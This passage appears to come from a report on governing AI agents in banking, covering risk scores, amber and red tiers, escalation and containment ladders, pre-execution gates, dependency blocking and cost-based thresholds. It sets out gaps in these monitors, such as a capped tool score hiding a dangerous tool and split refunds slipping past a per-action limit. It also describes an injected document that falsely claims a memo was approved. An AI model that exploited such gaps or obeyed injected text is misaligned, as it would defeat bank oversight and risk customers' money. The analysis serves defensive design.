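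Suppose the refund agent has an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4. Its order lookup adds 0.5 to the tool score, and refunds and emails add 5 each, because the bank can't take them back. R is 0.6 × (5 × 4) + 0.4 × (0.5 + 5 + 5) = 16.2, just inside the middle class.

The cap stops a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated inventory, an agent that indexes logs and documents has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding its tool weights to impact × autonomy would give 32, above the 28.5 cut-off for the highest class. With the cap and the weighting, it scores 9.2 and falls in the lowest class. The tool term can contribute at most 8 points, so tools alone can't move an agent out of the lowest class.

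Near a boundary, the number of tools alone can raise an agent's class, contrary to the stronger claim in their paper's abstract that it never can. An agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 11 has an R of 28.4. One more internal read-only tool raises R to 28.6, which puts the agent in the highest class.

A more serious problem is that the cap can hide a dangerous tool. If somebody gave the log indexer a wire-transfer tool, its raw tool score would rise from 30 to 35, but its capped score would stay at 20 and its R at 9.2. Even below the cap, adding a dangerous tool has little effect on R. The refund agent's second payment tool scored 100 as a deviation, but it would raise the agent's R by only 2 points, to 18.2, and leave it in the same class.

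The formula depends on somebody noticing the new tool and rating the agent's impact again. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner assign the impact score and the chief risk officer countersign it. If those two raised the indexer's impact to 10 and it could send money without approval, it would score the full 38. But if a human still had to approve every action, it would score only 14 and remain in the lowest class, even if that human approved actions carelessly. A simple safeguard would be to put any agent with an irreversible tool in at least the middle class. The cap of 20 has no empirical basis yet, since Narayanan and Nagaraj chose it for their simulation and say that a real system would need to calibrate it.

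### Why a high inherent score shouldn't contain an agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate a total that combines an agent's inherent risk with evidence that something has gone wrong. They start with R and add 15 points for each failed agent it depends on, directly or through others, and 5 points for each blocked one. They don't use this total to decide which agents to block, because a cutoff would also stop healthy agents with high inherent scores.

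A cut-off on the total would have worked badly in their simulation. A healthy credit-decision agent had a total of 33.8, while an internal data retriever that needed blocking because it depended on a failed agent had a total of 23.2. Any cut-off low enough to stop the retriever would also have stopped the credit agent. Their actual rule ignores R and blocks an agent if anything it depends on has failed or been blocked. This applies a version of the worst-indicator rule to a network of agents. They use the total only to show how serious the problem is.

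Inherent risk should therefore affect how much deviation the bank tolerates before it acts. It shouldn't count as deviation.

### CENTRY: estimating the hidden sources of risk

The rules above combine indicators regardless of why they changed. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose inferring the causes. They divide an AI system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and give each a budget. Nobody can observe these risks directly, so a monitoring program estimates them from what the system receives and does.

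In each cycle, the program predicts the next interaction and, once it happens, calculates a "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to that interaction. An interaction given a 50% probability has a surprise of 0.7, and one given 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The program then updates a probability distribution for each of the three hidden risks and converts each distribution into a rating from 0 to 1. When a rating is above its limit, the program can restrict a dataset, reduce computing power or switch to a safer model. Finally, it adjusts its predictions and its policy for intervening.

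Surprise alone doesn't decide the rating because, as Banerjee and Raju point out, an unexpected interaction may be harmless and a harmful one may look routine. For example, a $180 refund to a fraudster may look like any other refund.

The ratings could help the refund bank because they suggest a cause and take uncertainty into account. If refunds rose sharply, the program might attribute the rise to the order database rather than the model. But it can do so only if the two causes produce different behaviour. A database that wrongly marks parcels as lost and a model that has become too generous might both produce more refunds, at similar amounts, to similar customers. In that case, the program can't use the behaviour to distinguish the causes, and the ratings will mostly reflect its initial assumptions.

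Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this and prove an upper limit on how often the program identifies the wrong source when the traces are distinct. In their simplest case, where only one source has changed, the error rate is at most 7 × e^(−m²/8), where m is the size of the change relative to the noise. When m is 4, the limit is 95%, which gives almost no assurance. When m is 6, it is about 8%. The real error rate could be much lower, but measuring it would require a trial.

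They also show that the chance of a true risk exceeding its budget is at most the chance that the risk is over budget while its rating looks acceptable, plus the chance that the rating is over its limit. The program can try to reduce the second chance by keeping ratings below their limits. To trust the ratings, the bank would also need to find out how often the program misses a real risk, using cases in which the bank already knew the answer, such as faults it had introduced on purpose.

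Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY with theorems that hold under stated assumptions, and with an illustrative example. They describe several of the assumptions as strong and say that users should check them for each deployment. Someone still has to set a threshold for each of CENTRY's three ratings, and exceeding any one threshold calls for action, as under the worst-indicator rule.

### RiskGate: predicting the time to a limit

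RiskGate's viability index adds a forecast. For each constraint, the software calculates how much room is left:

margin = (limit − current value) ÷ limit

The margin is 1 when there is no deviation, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. Marín and Chaudhary use three margins: safety, fairness and stability. The safety margin is the smaller of the margins for drift in tool calls and drift in transaction outcomes. The fairness margin concerns differences in how often the software blocks different groups of customers, and the stability margin concerns how erratically the software's adaptive thresholds behave. The software limits each of the three margins to between −1 and 1. The index is their weighted average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

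RiskGate forecasts by fitting a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the line slopes downwards, RiskGate divides the current index by the rate of decline to estimate how many operations remain before the index reaches zero. This forecast would be useful for an agent, because a reading of 0.76 that is falling quickly calls for a different response from a steady 0.76.

Because the index is an average, good scores can offset a bad one. If safety and stability were perfect and fairness were as far beyond its limit as the scale allows, the index would be 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, which looks healthy. Marín and Chaudhary therefore also place each margin in one of three regions (interior, boundary or exterior, which roughly match green, amber and red) and assign the whole system the worst region that any margin falls in. In practice, RiskGate uses an average with overrides.

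The forecast has no such protection. In the paper's invented example, a credit agent decides 500 loan applications, and a gap slowly opens between the rates at which it blocks minority applicants and everyone else. After 300 applications, the index is 0.76 and is forecast to reach zero in another 1,219 operations. But the fairness margin alone will reach zero in 181. At application 500, fairness is past its limit while the index is still 0.63.

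An estimate that is too long is the opposite of conservative in a safety forecast because it encourages people to wait, although Marín and Chaudhary call this kind of error conservative. They suggest fixing it with a separate forecast for each constraint, which would have given the correct answer of 181 in this example.

In the example, RiskGate acts at application 300 because the gap between the groups has passed a fixed target, not because of the index or the forecast. An ordinary significance test would have raised an alarm 108 applications later. Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence. At application 300 the gap had a p-value of 0.15, which means that an agent treating both groups equally would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

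Marín and Chaudhary haven't evaluated RiskGate empirically. Their two examples apply its formulas to numbers they chose. In the credit example, the gap grows in a straight line, which is the easiest case for a straight-line forecast. A provider's model update could move an agent from green to red in one step, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

### Combining deviation and inherent risk in a table

A bank could use either system to supply an indicator, but it would still have to combine the result with inherent risk. Multiplying a deviation score by an inherent score would leave healthy agents green, since zero deviation gives zero, but it would also leave some low-risk agents green however far they deviated. For example, an opening-hours agent with an impact of 1, full autonomy and one read-only tool has an R of 3.2 out of 38. Even with the maximum deviation of 100, the product would be only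 about 8 out of 100, which is still green.

A table lets the bank choose each result directly. The table below is an illustration, and its numbers have no empirical basis. The deviation score is the average described at the start of this section.

| Deviation score | Lowest inherent risk class | Middle class | Highest class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 25 | Green | Green | Green |
| 25 to 39 | Green | Green | Amber |
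| 40 to 54 | Green | Amber | Red |
| 55 to 69 | Amber | Amber | Red |
| 70 or more, or any override | Red | Red | Red |

The top row is green and the bottom row is red for every inherent risk class. In the rows between, agents that could do more harm reach amber and red sooner. They will also trigger more false alarms, which may be a problem if customers are waiting for their wire transfers.

The refund agent is in the middle class, so its average of 32.5 would make it green without an override. But its unapproved payment tool is an override, which moves it to the bottom row and makes it red. A wire-transfer agent in the highest class with the same average and no override would be amber.

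## What should each tier trigger?

The refund agent is red because somebody gave it a second payment tool. The bank now has to respond, and its options range from making a log entry to suspending an agent that thousands of customers rely on. It should decide in advance which responses each tier triggers.

### A ladder of seven responses

The table shows one possible ladder for the refund agent. Its steps draw on several published proposals, but the time limits are illustrative and have no record of use in practice.

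| Response | Trigger | Who may order it | Time limit | Cost of a false alarm | Refunds already under way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Log | Every check, including green ones | Software | None | Storage | Continue |
| 2. Notify the owner | First amber reading | Software | Owner replies within an hour | A few minutes of the owner's time | Continue |
| 3. Review a sample | Amber reading that the owner can't explain | Owner or risk team | One working day | A few hours of a reviewer's time | Continue |
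| 4. Require approval for each action | Amber reading on an agent that makes irreversible payments | Software, owner or risk team | Until the review ends | Slower refunds and more work for staff | Payments already sent go through; the rest wait for approval |
| 5. Remove tools or permissions | Red reading that concerns one tool | Software or anyone on duty | One day, then restore or suspend | Staff do that part of the work by hand | Finish or cancel the current payment, then block the tool |
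| 6. Suspend | Red reading that concerns the whole agent, or a review that misses its deadline | Software or anyone on duty | Until reinstatement | The whole service stops | Take no new cases; bring open ones to a safe point and pass them to staff |
| 7. Roll back | A harmful change, with a sound earlier version to return to | Owner proposes, risk team approves | Agent stays suspended until it passes its tests | Loss of legitimate changes made since | Suspend first, then check payments against the bank's records |

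Steps 2 to 4 belong to amber and steps 5 to 7 to red. Requiring approval counts as amber because the agent can still do all of its work, only more slowly. An agent doesn't have to go through the steps in order. The bank would go straight to step 5 and block the second payment tool, while the agent carried on paying through the approved one. If the log showed that the agent had already paid anyone through the second tool, the bank would suspend the agent.

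Banks usually split this kind of authority between a first line, which runs the business, and a second line, which sets risk standards and challenges the first. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to agents. The first line monitors the agent and fixes problems within approved limits. The second line decides whether the thresholds are adequate and whether the agent needs validating again. Security and operations staff make sure nobody can bypass the controls or the logs.

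It would be sensible to let many people stop an agent but few restart it. The refund agent's owner wants fast refunds and so has a reason to call an alarm false. The risk team should therefore have to agree before anyone restarts a suspended agent.

"Roll back" can mean restoring an earlier configuration or reversing what the agent did, and the bank can only count on restoring the configuration. It can reload last week's prompt in seconds, but it can't take back a refund that a fraudster has already withdrawn. Reloading the prompt also won't undo a change by the model's provider or remove misleading notes the agent has saved in its memory.

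### Stopping in the middle of a transaction

Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework from staff in Barclays' model risk department, gives the example of a trading agent shut down halfway through a set of trades. The agent may have bought one asset but not yet made the offsetting trade, which leaves the bank exposed to a fall in the asset's price.

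The refund agent has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it pays the customer, marks the order as refunded and then sends an email. If the bank cuts it off after the payment but before it marks the order, the order will still look unrefunded, and whoever takes over may pay the customer again. The safe points to stop it are before the payment and after it has marked the order. The software could give the agent 30 seconds to reach the next safe point, then cut it off whether or not it has reached one. Giving each refund a unique reference number would add a second protection, because the payment system could reject a second payment with the same number.

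For a trading agent, reaching a safe point may require more trades. The bank could withdraw the agent's permission to open new positions while letting it close existing ones, or hand the open positions to a human trader. Someone has to define these safe points when the bank approves the agent, because nobody will have time during an incident.

Waiting for a safe point is a mistake when completing the transaction would cause the harm. If the refund agent is halfway through a payment with the unapproved tool, the bank should block the payment at once and correct the records afterwards.

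### The two-stage rule for review and quarantine

Narayanan and Nagaraj give a precise rule for choosing between review and suspension. It uses D, which measures how far an agent's written reasoning has moved from the approved reasoning, and δ, an alarm threshold based on the normal variation in approved runs.

- If D is δ or less, the agent stays in service.
- If D is above δ but no more than 1.5δ, the agent goes under review. It keeps working, and so do the agents that depend on it. A person reads a random sample of its recent chains of thought and checks them against the tasks it is supposed to do.
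- If D is above 1.5δ, or if a review is still unresolved at its deadline, the software quarantines the agent and blocks every agent that depends on it. The deadline is 2 days for the highest inherent risk class, 5 days for the middle class and 14 days for the lowest. The agent can return only after it passes the full set of tests for its class, which the authors call the Validation Gate.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use two levels because δ comes from a false-alarm budget, so even a healthy agent will sometimes exceed it. If a single cut-off triggered quarantine, setting it low would suspend many healthy agents, each of which would have to repeat its full tests, while setting it high would leave faulty agents running for longer. They argue that one number isn't enough to decide both whether a person should take a look and whether the agent should stop. Under their rule, most false alarms lead only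 to a review, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

The range for review is narrow, however. In the simulation, δ is about 0.03 for the middle class, or an angle of about 14 degrees between the approved and recent averages. Quarantine begins at 0.045, or about 17 degrees. A gradual change might spend some time between these values, but a sudden one could easily skip review.

No agent in the simulation went under review. Healthy agents had a D of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times δ, while those with artificial drift had a D of 3.3 to 8.3 times δ. The simulation therefore tested the extremes, but not whether reviewers reach the right decision or finish on time.

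A random sample can miss rare faults here, as it can when people certify the baseline. The reviewer would do better to read the runs farthest from the approved average, along with the largest refunds.

The deadline is probably the most useful part of the rule, because it stops an organisation from leaving an agent in amber indefinitely. But it also gives a busy reviewer a reason to clear the agent without looking properly. The rule would be stronger if the reviewer had to record which runs they read and what explained the change. It should also specify what happens if D falls back below δ before anyone has found the cause. The refund bank should finish the review even then, since the problem may return.

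### Limiting an agent without suspending it

Wang and colleagues propose four levels of containment, most of which leave an agent doing some useful work.

- **Monitoring:** the agent carries on, but the software records more of what it does and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
- **Planning intervention:** the agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
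- **Tool restriction:** the agent loses some tools, or gets safer versions that can only read data.
- **Isolation:** the agent runs in a simulated environment, where its tools return realistic answers but have no effect on the outside world.

They would shut an agent down completely only for a critical violation that these measures had failed to contain.

The most useful level depends on the agent's work. Planning intervention suits an agent with long tasks, such as one that rebalances a portfolio over several hours. For the refund agent, whose tasks last about a minute, planning intervention would be almost the same as suspension. Tool restriction suits the refund agent better, because the agent could still look up orders and prepare refunds for staff to issue.

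Isolating the agent would let the bank study it without risking money, but the agent would receive confirmations of refunds that nobody had paid. If it could still email customers, it would tell them their money was on its way. The bank should therefore give the agent copies of requests and have staff handle the real ones.

Wang and colleagues choose a level by combining the agent's inherent risk class with its context, including how much money is at stake and how hard a mistake would be to reverse. Their formula picks the most probable level given those facts, but they don't explain how to estimate the probabilities. Their example for an investment bank is easier to use. A trading agent gets extra monitoring if it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, loses tools if it tries to trade an unauthorised instrument, and goes into isolation if a position exceeds 150%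 of its limit.

In this example, an agent with a position at 140% of its limit would not lose its tools or be isolated. A check before each trade could have kept the position below 100%, so the isolation rule makes sense only as a backup for when that check fails.

Wang and colleagues report that their system detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios but blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations before completion. The two systems they compared it with blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. These results are weak evidence because language models generated and scored both the scenarios and the governance logs. Still, the gap between detection and blocking suggests that a system can detect a violation without stopping it in time.

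Szpruch and colleagues also describe "tier-based containment", but their four tiers classify agents by inherent risk. The lowest tier covers assistants that only draft or summarise, and the highest covers systems that can take irreversible actions on their own. The tier determines which controls an agent has from the start. In the lowest tier, the agent can only read data and a person reviews its work. In the highest, the agent can do nothing without explicit permission, critical actions need separate approval, and any violation interrupts the run immediately.

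When an agent tries to exceed its authority, Szpruch and colleagues want the system to contain, restrict, escalate or stop according to fixed rules. They don't say how large a deviation should trigger each response, so their scheme complements the deviation tiers. The inherent risk class could determine which controls the refund agent always has, and the deviation tier could determine when to tighten them.

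They also distinguish two reasons for passing a case to a person, which would help the reviewer. An agent "escalates" when it has a possible answer but can't confirm it, and "abstains" when it runs out of permitted steps before reaching a verified result. For example, an agent might escalate a refund because the courier's records contradict each other, which leaves the reviewer one fact to check. After an abstention, the reviewer may have to start the case again.

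### Repairing or replacing the agent

An escalation ladder can also include repairs to the agent. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ladder of this kind for future mobile networks, in which a large AI model supervises small agents that adjust the radio equipment. When an agent's inputs or outputs have drifted for some time, the system first recalibrates how it scales the agent's data. If that doesn't work, it retrains part of the agent on recent data. After a limited number of failed attempts, it replaces the agent with another from a register, or falls back on a simple set of safety rules if no substitute exists. The system logs every step.

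The paper reports a test of this in an emulation on one workstation, with drift introduced artificially. The system's responses ranged from recalibration to swapping in another agent. The paper leaves the statistical test, its threshold and the length of the monitoring period to a later study of real deployments.

Automatic retraining fits a radio network better than a bank. A network can measure signal quality within moments of a repair, but the bank whose agent issues refunds may not learn for weeks that a refund was wrong. Retraining also creates a new model version that nobody has approved, which would replace an approved agent that had drifted. The bank should treat any retraining as a change that needs approval and carry it out while the agent is suspended.

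The substitute and the safety rules would be useful in a bank if the bank approved them in advance. For example, a simple program could refund up to $50 when the courier has confirmed that a parcel is lost, and send everything else to staff. Customers with straightforward claims would still get their money during a suspension.

A tested substitute would be especially useful when a provider changes its model. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as they detect a new model version and retest the agent before it returns, with no waivers for the two higher risk classes. If a bank ran 40 such agents on the same model, it might have to suspend all 40 after one update. The bank could avoid this by testing the new version before moving to it, as long as the provider kept the old one available. Otherwise, it would need substitutes that run on another model.

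### Two answers to a changed prompt

Narayanan and Nagaraj also skip the review stage when an agent's prompt doesn't match the registered hash. The software raises an alert and suspends the agent until somebody reviews the change. Quadri's KYA software instead sends a reviewer a list of the changed fields, and the reviewer decides what to do.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's approach stops the service even when someone only corrects a typo. Under Quadri's approach, if somebody deleted the instruction to check orders, the refund agent could keep paying refunds without checking orders until the reviewer read the message. Immediate suspension is therefore safer for an agent that sends money, while an alert is probably enough for one that gives out opening hours.

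The bank can reduce false alarms from unrecorded edits by requiring every edit to go through the registry. It could also have the software reload the last approved prompt after a mismatch, so customers still get refunds while the reviewer examines the change. But whoever changed the prompt may have changed other things too, so reloading the prompt is safe only if the rest of the configuration still matches its approved version.

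Narayanan and Nagaraj treat every prompt edit as a model change that requires the Validation Gate. For an agent in the highest class, that includes building a new reasoning baseline from at least 500 runs. This seems excessive for fixing a typo, and it might tempt staff to put off useful corrections. A reviewer who has seen exactly what changed could approve a shorter set of tests for edits that don't touch the agent's rules, although even small changes in wording can affect a language model's behavior.

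### Blocking an action before it happens

Suspending an agent after a bad reading does not reverse the payments it has already made. Suppose the bank's refund agent speeds up to 30 refunds a minute, averaging $150 each. If the agent keeps working while a person takes 15 minutes to review an alarm, it will pay out 30 × 15 × $150 = $67,500. Most of these refunds may be correct, so this is the amount at risk, not the expected loss. The total would be $32.4 million over the five days that Narayanan and Nagaraj allow for an agent in the middle class.

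Doyle-Spare argues for a pre-execution gate because monitoring cannot prevent an action that has already begun, especially when an agent works quickly and without supervision. Her gate holds any action based on an unauthorised definition until a person, or an escalation rule the bank authorised in advance, confirms the right definition.

She also argues that after an agent acts, other systems may accept its conclusion as settled. In her banking example, a wrong definition can spread from customer checks and credit decisions into reports and regulatory filings. By the time a monthly review finds the error, the bank may have to correct many records, whereas the gate would have stopped the error before it spread.

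Narayanan and Nagaraj's case for two levels applies much more strongly to the tiers, which decide whether an agent may stay in service, than to the yes-or-no refund gate, which decides whether a single payment may proceed. If the gate is wrong, one customer waits a little longer, but a wrongful quarantine stops refunds for everyone and forces the agent to repeat its tests.

Frequent false alarms at a gate would still take a lot of staff time. If the bank processes 30 refunds a minute and the gate wrongly holds 1% of them, staff would have 18 extra cases an hour. At two minutes each, those cases would take 36 minutes of staff time every hour. If the gate wrongly held 5%, the bank would need three people working constantly on refunds that were fine.

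How well the gate works therefore depends on its test. Szpruch and colleagues say a binding control should be a fixed rule applied to measurable facts. They would not rely on embedding similarity or another language model's judgement, since both can miss a negation. By that standard, the refund gate could check the $200 limit and the courier's record. Doyle-Spare's index would be a poor basis for blocking payments if it compared definitions by embedding. The same objection applies to automatic quarantine based on D.

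Szpruch and colleagues give the example of an agent that drafts credit memos and retrieves a document with a hidden instruction claiming that the credit committee has approved the memo for release. An agent that relies on its prompt might believe this and send the memo out. In their design, the release step stays unavailable until the system has logged an authenticated approval, so the document's text makes no difference. This protection is convincing because it doesn't require the agent to recognise the trick, though they describe it as a worked example and haven't tested it in service.

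A gate also needs a rule for when its check fails. Szpruch and colleagues want controls on the most dangerous agents to "fail closed", meaning that no action proceeds until the check works again. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, would accept some missed violations in their system that checks sequences of events, because wrongly stopping legitimate work is often worse. That tradeoff could be reasonable for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but it's hard to defend for one that makes wire transfers.

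They also claim that late log entries can never make their system stop legitimate work. This seems wrong for their own example, in which a manager must approve a transfer within 60 seconds. If the manager approves after 50 seconds but the record arrives after 70, the approval will appear to be missing at the deadline.

Gates also usually evaluate one action at a time, so a large refund split into two small ones would pass the $200 check. They can't detect a rise in the refund share from 20% to 35% either. The bank still needs the tiers to catch patterns like these, and it can use the tiers to set how strict the gate is.

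| Deviation tier | Looking up an order | Refund up to $200 | Refund above $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Proceeds | Proceeds if the order and the limit check out | Waits for a person |
| Amber | Proceeds | Proceeds up to $50 if the checks pass; larger ones wait for a person | Waits for a person |
| Red | Proceeds if the problem concerns only payments | Blocked | Blocked |

Refunds issued without human approval during a 15-minute amber review could then total at most 30 × 15 × $50 = $22,500. If the bank also limited the agent to five automatic refunds a minute, the maximum would fall to $3,750. Customers would wait longer, but the bank could keep the service running during the review.

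### When containment should spread to other agents

Containing one agent may not be enough if others rely on its work. Narayanan and Nagaraj map these dependencies in a graph, where one agent depends on another if it uses the other's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails its tests or goes into quarantine, their software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. An agent that is only under review doesn't affect the others.

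When the trade execution agent failed in the simulation, the rule blocked six of the other 16 agents. Two of the six used the failed agent's output directly, and the other four used it through another agent. One of those four, which alerts staff when a trading limit is breached, also took data from a healthy agent, but the rule still blocked it. The software labels direct dependents differently from more distant ones, so staff can start with those closest to the failure.

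The authors prove that their rule blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, but not that those agents would have done any harm. The simulation added artificial drift to all six, so it can't measure how often a real failure would affect downstream agents.

The rule also blocked the agent that monitors position limits. The simulated bank would therefore lose two of its warnings about excessive trading just after its trading agent had failed. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision of an entire trading desk. It would be better to keep such agents running on data from an independent source, such as the exchange's record of trades, and tell staff that the usual source is unreliable.

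The refund bank could decide whether to stop each dependent agent based on what it does with the suspect output. An agent that automatically orders replacement goods after each refund should stop, because a mistaken refund would lead to a mistaken order. An agent that drafts a weekly summary could continue with a warning attached. A fraud monitor should keep running, using the payment system's records. The timing of the fault matters too, since a report based on last month's refunds is still sound if the fault began yesterday.

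When containment extends to every agent that depends on a suspended one, a false alarm can stop many agents. In the simulation, the low-risk agent that formats reports depends on six others, directly or indirectly. If each of the six had an independent 1% chance of a false suspension on any given day, the formatter would be stopped on about 5.9% of days. An organisation with long chains of agents should therefore set a lower false-alarm rate for agents that many others depend on.

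Permissions can spread in a different direction from data. Wang and colleagues consider agents that create subagents and pass on some of their permissions. If the bank takes away the refund agent's payment tool but not its subagents' copies, the agent can ask a subagent to pay. The restriction therefore has to apply to the subagents too. When a subagent misbehaves, Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent that created it more closely, to check whether it is supervising its subagents properly.

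Some agents depend on each other in a circle. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle this by treating each round of the loop as a separate copy of the agents and setting a maximum number of rounds. A failure in one round then blocks later rounds but not earlier ones. The bank would still need to check the earlier rounds if it didn't know when the fault began.

### Returning an agent to service

Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule, a quarantined agent has to pass the full Validation Gate, even if the alarm was false. The gate tests an agent in the highest class with manipulative prompts and with every tool setting pushed to its limits, and the agent also needs a new reasoning baseline, while an agent in the lowest class needs only a check of its outputs. The software records when the agent passed, the test version and the hash of the agent's prompt.

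Passing the tests is good evidence only if they cover the fault. The agent passed them before it went wrong, so it could pass again with the same problem. The bank needs to find the cause and add a test that reproduces it. Szpruch and colleagues recommend turning each incident into a permanent test for every agent that uses the same capability. If the refund agent paid for a delivered parcel because of a misleading order note, other agents that read order notes should be tested on that case too.

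The bank should also compare the refund agent's payments with the order records, correct any wrong refunds and remove notes that the agent saved during the faulty period. The agents that depended on it need the same check. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule, a blocked agent can return once it passes its own tests and nothing it depends on is failed or blocked, but it may have stored bad data in the meantime.

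The agent can regain its powers in stages. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which agents earn autonomy over four levels by showing that they are trustworthy. It also describes "just-in-time" access, where an agent receives a permission for one task and loses it when the task ends. The refund agent could start by preparing refunds for staff to approve, then issue refunds up to $50 by itself, and later return to its $200 limit. At each stage, the bank could give it access to the payment tool for one refund at a time.

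An agent might return sooner after a false alarm. If its configuration matches the approved copy and the review finds an innocent explanation, repeating every test may not be worth the effort. The risk team should decide, because the owner has an incentive to call every alarm false.

Sometimes the investigation finds that the approved state is out of date. If a faulty product has caused a lasting rise in valid claims, the refund agent may be right to issue more refunds. The bank can then approve a new baseline, but it should also keep comparing the agent with the original baseline. Otherwise, the bank could approve five rises of three percentage points each, taking the refund share from 20% to 35%, without the agent ever reaching the red tier.

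## Where should the thresholds between tiers be set?

The thresholds in the examples so far, such as 40 for amber and 70 for red, only illustrate how the tiers work. To choose real ones, a bank could start from its risk appetite, the agent's past behaviour, a legal or contractual limit, or the cost of a wrong decision. The best starting point depends mainly on the kind of number the indicator produces.

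### Four starting points

Risk appetite is a good basis for thresholds when managers understand the indicator's units. A bank's board can decide to accept $5,000 a month in wrongful refunds, and staff can turn that into a cap on the number of refunds the bank later has to reverse. A Population Stability Index has no direct meaning in money or harm, so the board has no sensible way to decide how high a value to accept.

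The Institute of Operational Risk advises firms to collect data on an indicator for at least six months, and preferably a year, before setting its first threshold. It says they should then compare the historical range with their risk appetite and targets, and set the threshold where the values begin to cause slight discomfort. O'Reilly's extract seems to disagree, since it objects to starting from the available data. But a bank needs its appetite to decide how much harm is too much, and the data to see which readings are unusual.

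A year is a long time to wait with an agent, since the provider may replace the model before it ends. But two weeks at 1,000 calls a day would give the bank a precise estimate of the refund share, though not of how it changes in the busy season. The bank could set provisional thresholds after two weeks and have staff approve more refunds until it has data from a busy season.

A legal or contractual limit gives a firm number, but the warning has to come before the limit is reached. The *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021), from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, cover indicators that warn a bank of a coming crisis, such as falling capital. The EBA found that many banks had set their thresholds so close to the legal minimum that the warning lost much of its value. It now wants thresholds well above the minimum. A breach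 requires the bank to consider its position but not to take any particular action, which is close to what amber means for an agent.

For the refund agent, the margin could depend on how fast the error rate can rise. Suppose a contract requires that fewer than 1% of refunds go to the wrong account. If the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the bank needs three days to investigate and fix a fault, amber should start no higher than 0.7%.

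| Kind of indicator | Example for the refund agent | Where to start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count or rate | Refunds the bank later reverses | Risk appetite or the cost of errors, checked against past values |
| Rate with an outside limit | Refunds sent to the wrong account | The limit, minus a margin for the time needed to act |
| Statistical distance | Population Stability Index, or drift in reasoning | Past behaviour of an agent known to be normal |
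| Yes-or-no breach | Refund above $200 with no approval | The rule itself, so one breach is enough |

Thresholds for counts need some care because counts rise with the volume of work and are always whole numbers. If a normal agent averages four reversed refunds a day, and they occur independently, a threshold of eight would flag about 5.1% of normal days and a threshold of nine about 2.1%, so no threshold would flag exactly 3%.

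### Calculating thresholds from costs

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to do nothing, order a test or treat a patient straight away. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower probability, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. The same reasoning can be used to set the thresholds between the green, amber and red tiers.

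Let p be the chance that a deviation in the refund agent is harmful, and suppose the bank has estimated the following costs, which are invented. Ignoring a harmful deviation loses $100,000. Suspending the agent costs $2,000 and prevents the whole loss. A review costs $100, but 20% of the loss occurs while it is under way, and if the reviewer finds harm the bank then has to suspend the agent as well. The expected costs are:

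- **Continue:** 100,000p
- **Review:** 100 + 20,000p + 2,000p = 100 + 22,000p
- **Suspend:** 2,000

Amber should cover deviations whose probability of being harmful, p, is between about 0.13% and 8.6%. At the lower threshold, continuing and reviewing cost the same: 100,000p = 100 + 22,000p, so p = 100 ÷ 78,000. At the upper threshold, reviewing and suspending cost the same: 100 + 22,000p = 2,000, so p = 1,900 ÷ 22,000. A review is worth its cost even if only one deviation in 780 is harmful, because it costs so little compared with the loss.

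A larger loss lowers both thresholds:

| Loss from ignoring a harmful deviation | Review is cheapest from | Suspension is cheapest from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 1.7% | 47.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.13% | 8.6% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.013% | 0.94% |

This is the economic case for stricter thresholds in the higher inherent risk classes. But an agent that could cause large losses may also be expensive to suspend. If suspension cost $20,000 instead of $2,000 and the loss stayed at $100,000, red would start at about 50%, while amber would still start at about 0.17%. The bank should therefore be quick to review an important agent, but may have good reason to be slower to suspend it.

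The thresholds also depend on the speed of the review. If 60% of the loss occurred during the review, red would start at about 3.1%. If 93% did, there would be no amber tier, because the review would finish too late to prevent much of the loss.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they missed a fifth of harmful deviations, reviewing would cost 100 + 37,600p, and suspension would become cheapest at about 5%. Treating every review as a pass or a fail may also make amber too narrow. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the medical model leads to too little testing because it treats every test result as a yes or a no, when many tests give a graded result. A reviewer's report is often graded too. A report of "Probably harmless, but I couldn't explain three of the refunds" gives the bank more information than a simple pass, and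 the bank can act on it differently depending on how worried it already was.

### Turning a reading into a probability

The hard part is finding p. Suppose an indicator flags 5% of checks on a normal agent and 75% of checks on an agent with a harmful deviation. The meaning of a flag still depends on how common harmful deviations are:

| Harmful deviations among all checks | Chance that a flagged agent is harmful | Cheapest response |
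| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.075% | Continue |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | Review |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | Suspend |

The same flag could justify any of the three tiers, and a bank with a new agent has almost no data to show which row applies. The bank would also need to know how p changes with the size of the reading, since a value far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one just above it.

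An indicator that ranks agents well from least to most suspicious does not by itself determine which thresholds to use in service. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes this point about monitors that read a model's internal activations. Setting thresholds is a separate step that requires data from the environment where the monitor will run.

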